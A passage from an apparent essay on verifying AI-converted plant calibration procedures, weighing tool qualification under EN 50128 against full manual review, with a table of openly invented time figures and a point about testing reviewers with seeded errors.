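A plant could reasonably argue that none of this is necessary if a competent engineer checks every draft in full. Bagnara quotes a rule in the railway standard EN 50128 that supports this. When a tool replaces manual work, the user can establish the integrity of its output through "the same process steps" as for manual work. So a plant that has always had a second engineer compare each converted procedure with the old one could keep doing that.

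Validas argues that this can be the expensive option, because verifying everything that a TCL1 tool produces may cost more than qualifying it. Validas would profit from the qualification, but some invented figures for the calibration procedures show how much time is at stake:

| Arrangement | Hours per procedure | Hours saved over 1,000 procedures |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer converts the procedure (6 h) and another compares it with the old text (2 h) | 8 | – |
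| AI converts it, two engineers compare it independently | 4 | 4,000 |
| AI converts it, one engineer compares it | 2 | 6,000 |
| AI converts it, one engineer reads only the draft | 0.75 | 7,250 |

Full manual review is worth the time for this job. With one complete comparison, the plant gives up only 17% of the time it could save by skimming. With two, which also replace the author's knowledge of each step, it gives up 45% but still halves the original effort.

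The plant would still be claiming that its reviewers catch nearly everything, but Biro's physicians, who were also supposed to check every draft, missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. So a plant that relies on manual review needs to test its reviewers with seeded errors as much as one that qualifies its workflow. It can choose a less demanding target if it has a second reviewer or tests the switches later.

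Full review takes much more effort when there is no earlier text. To review a hazard analysis, the engineer has to list the hazards independently, which is most of the work of producing one. A plant that does this properly might get a better analysis but would save little time.
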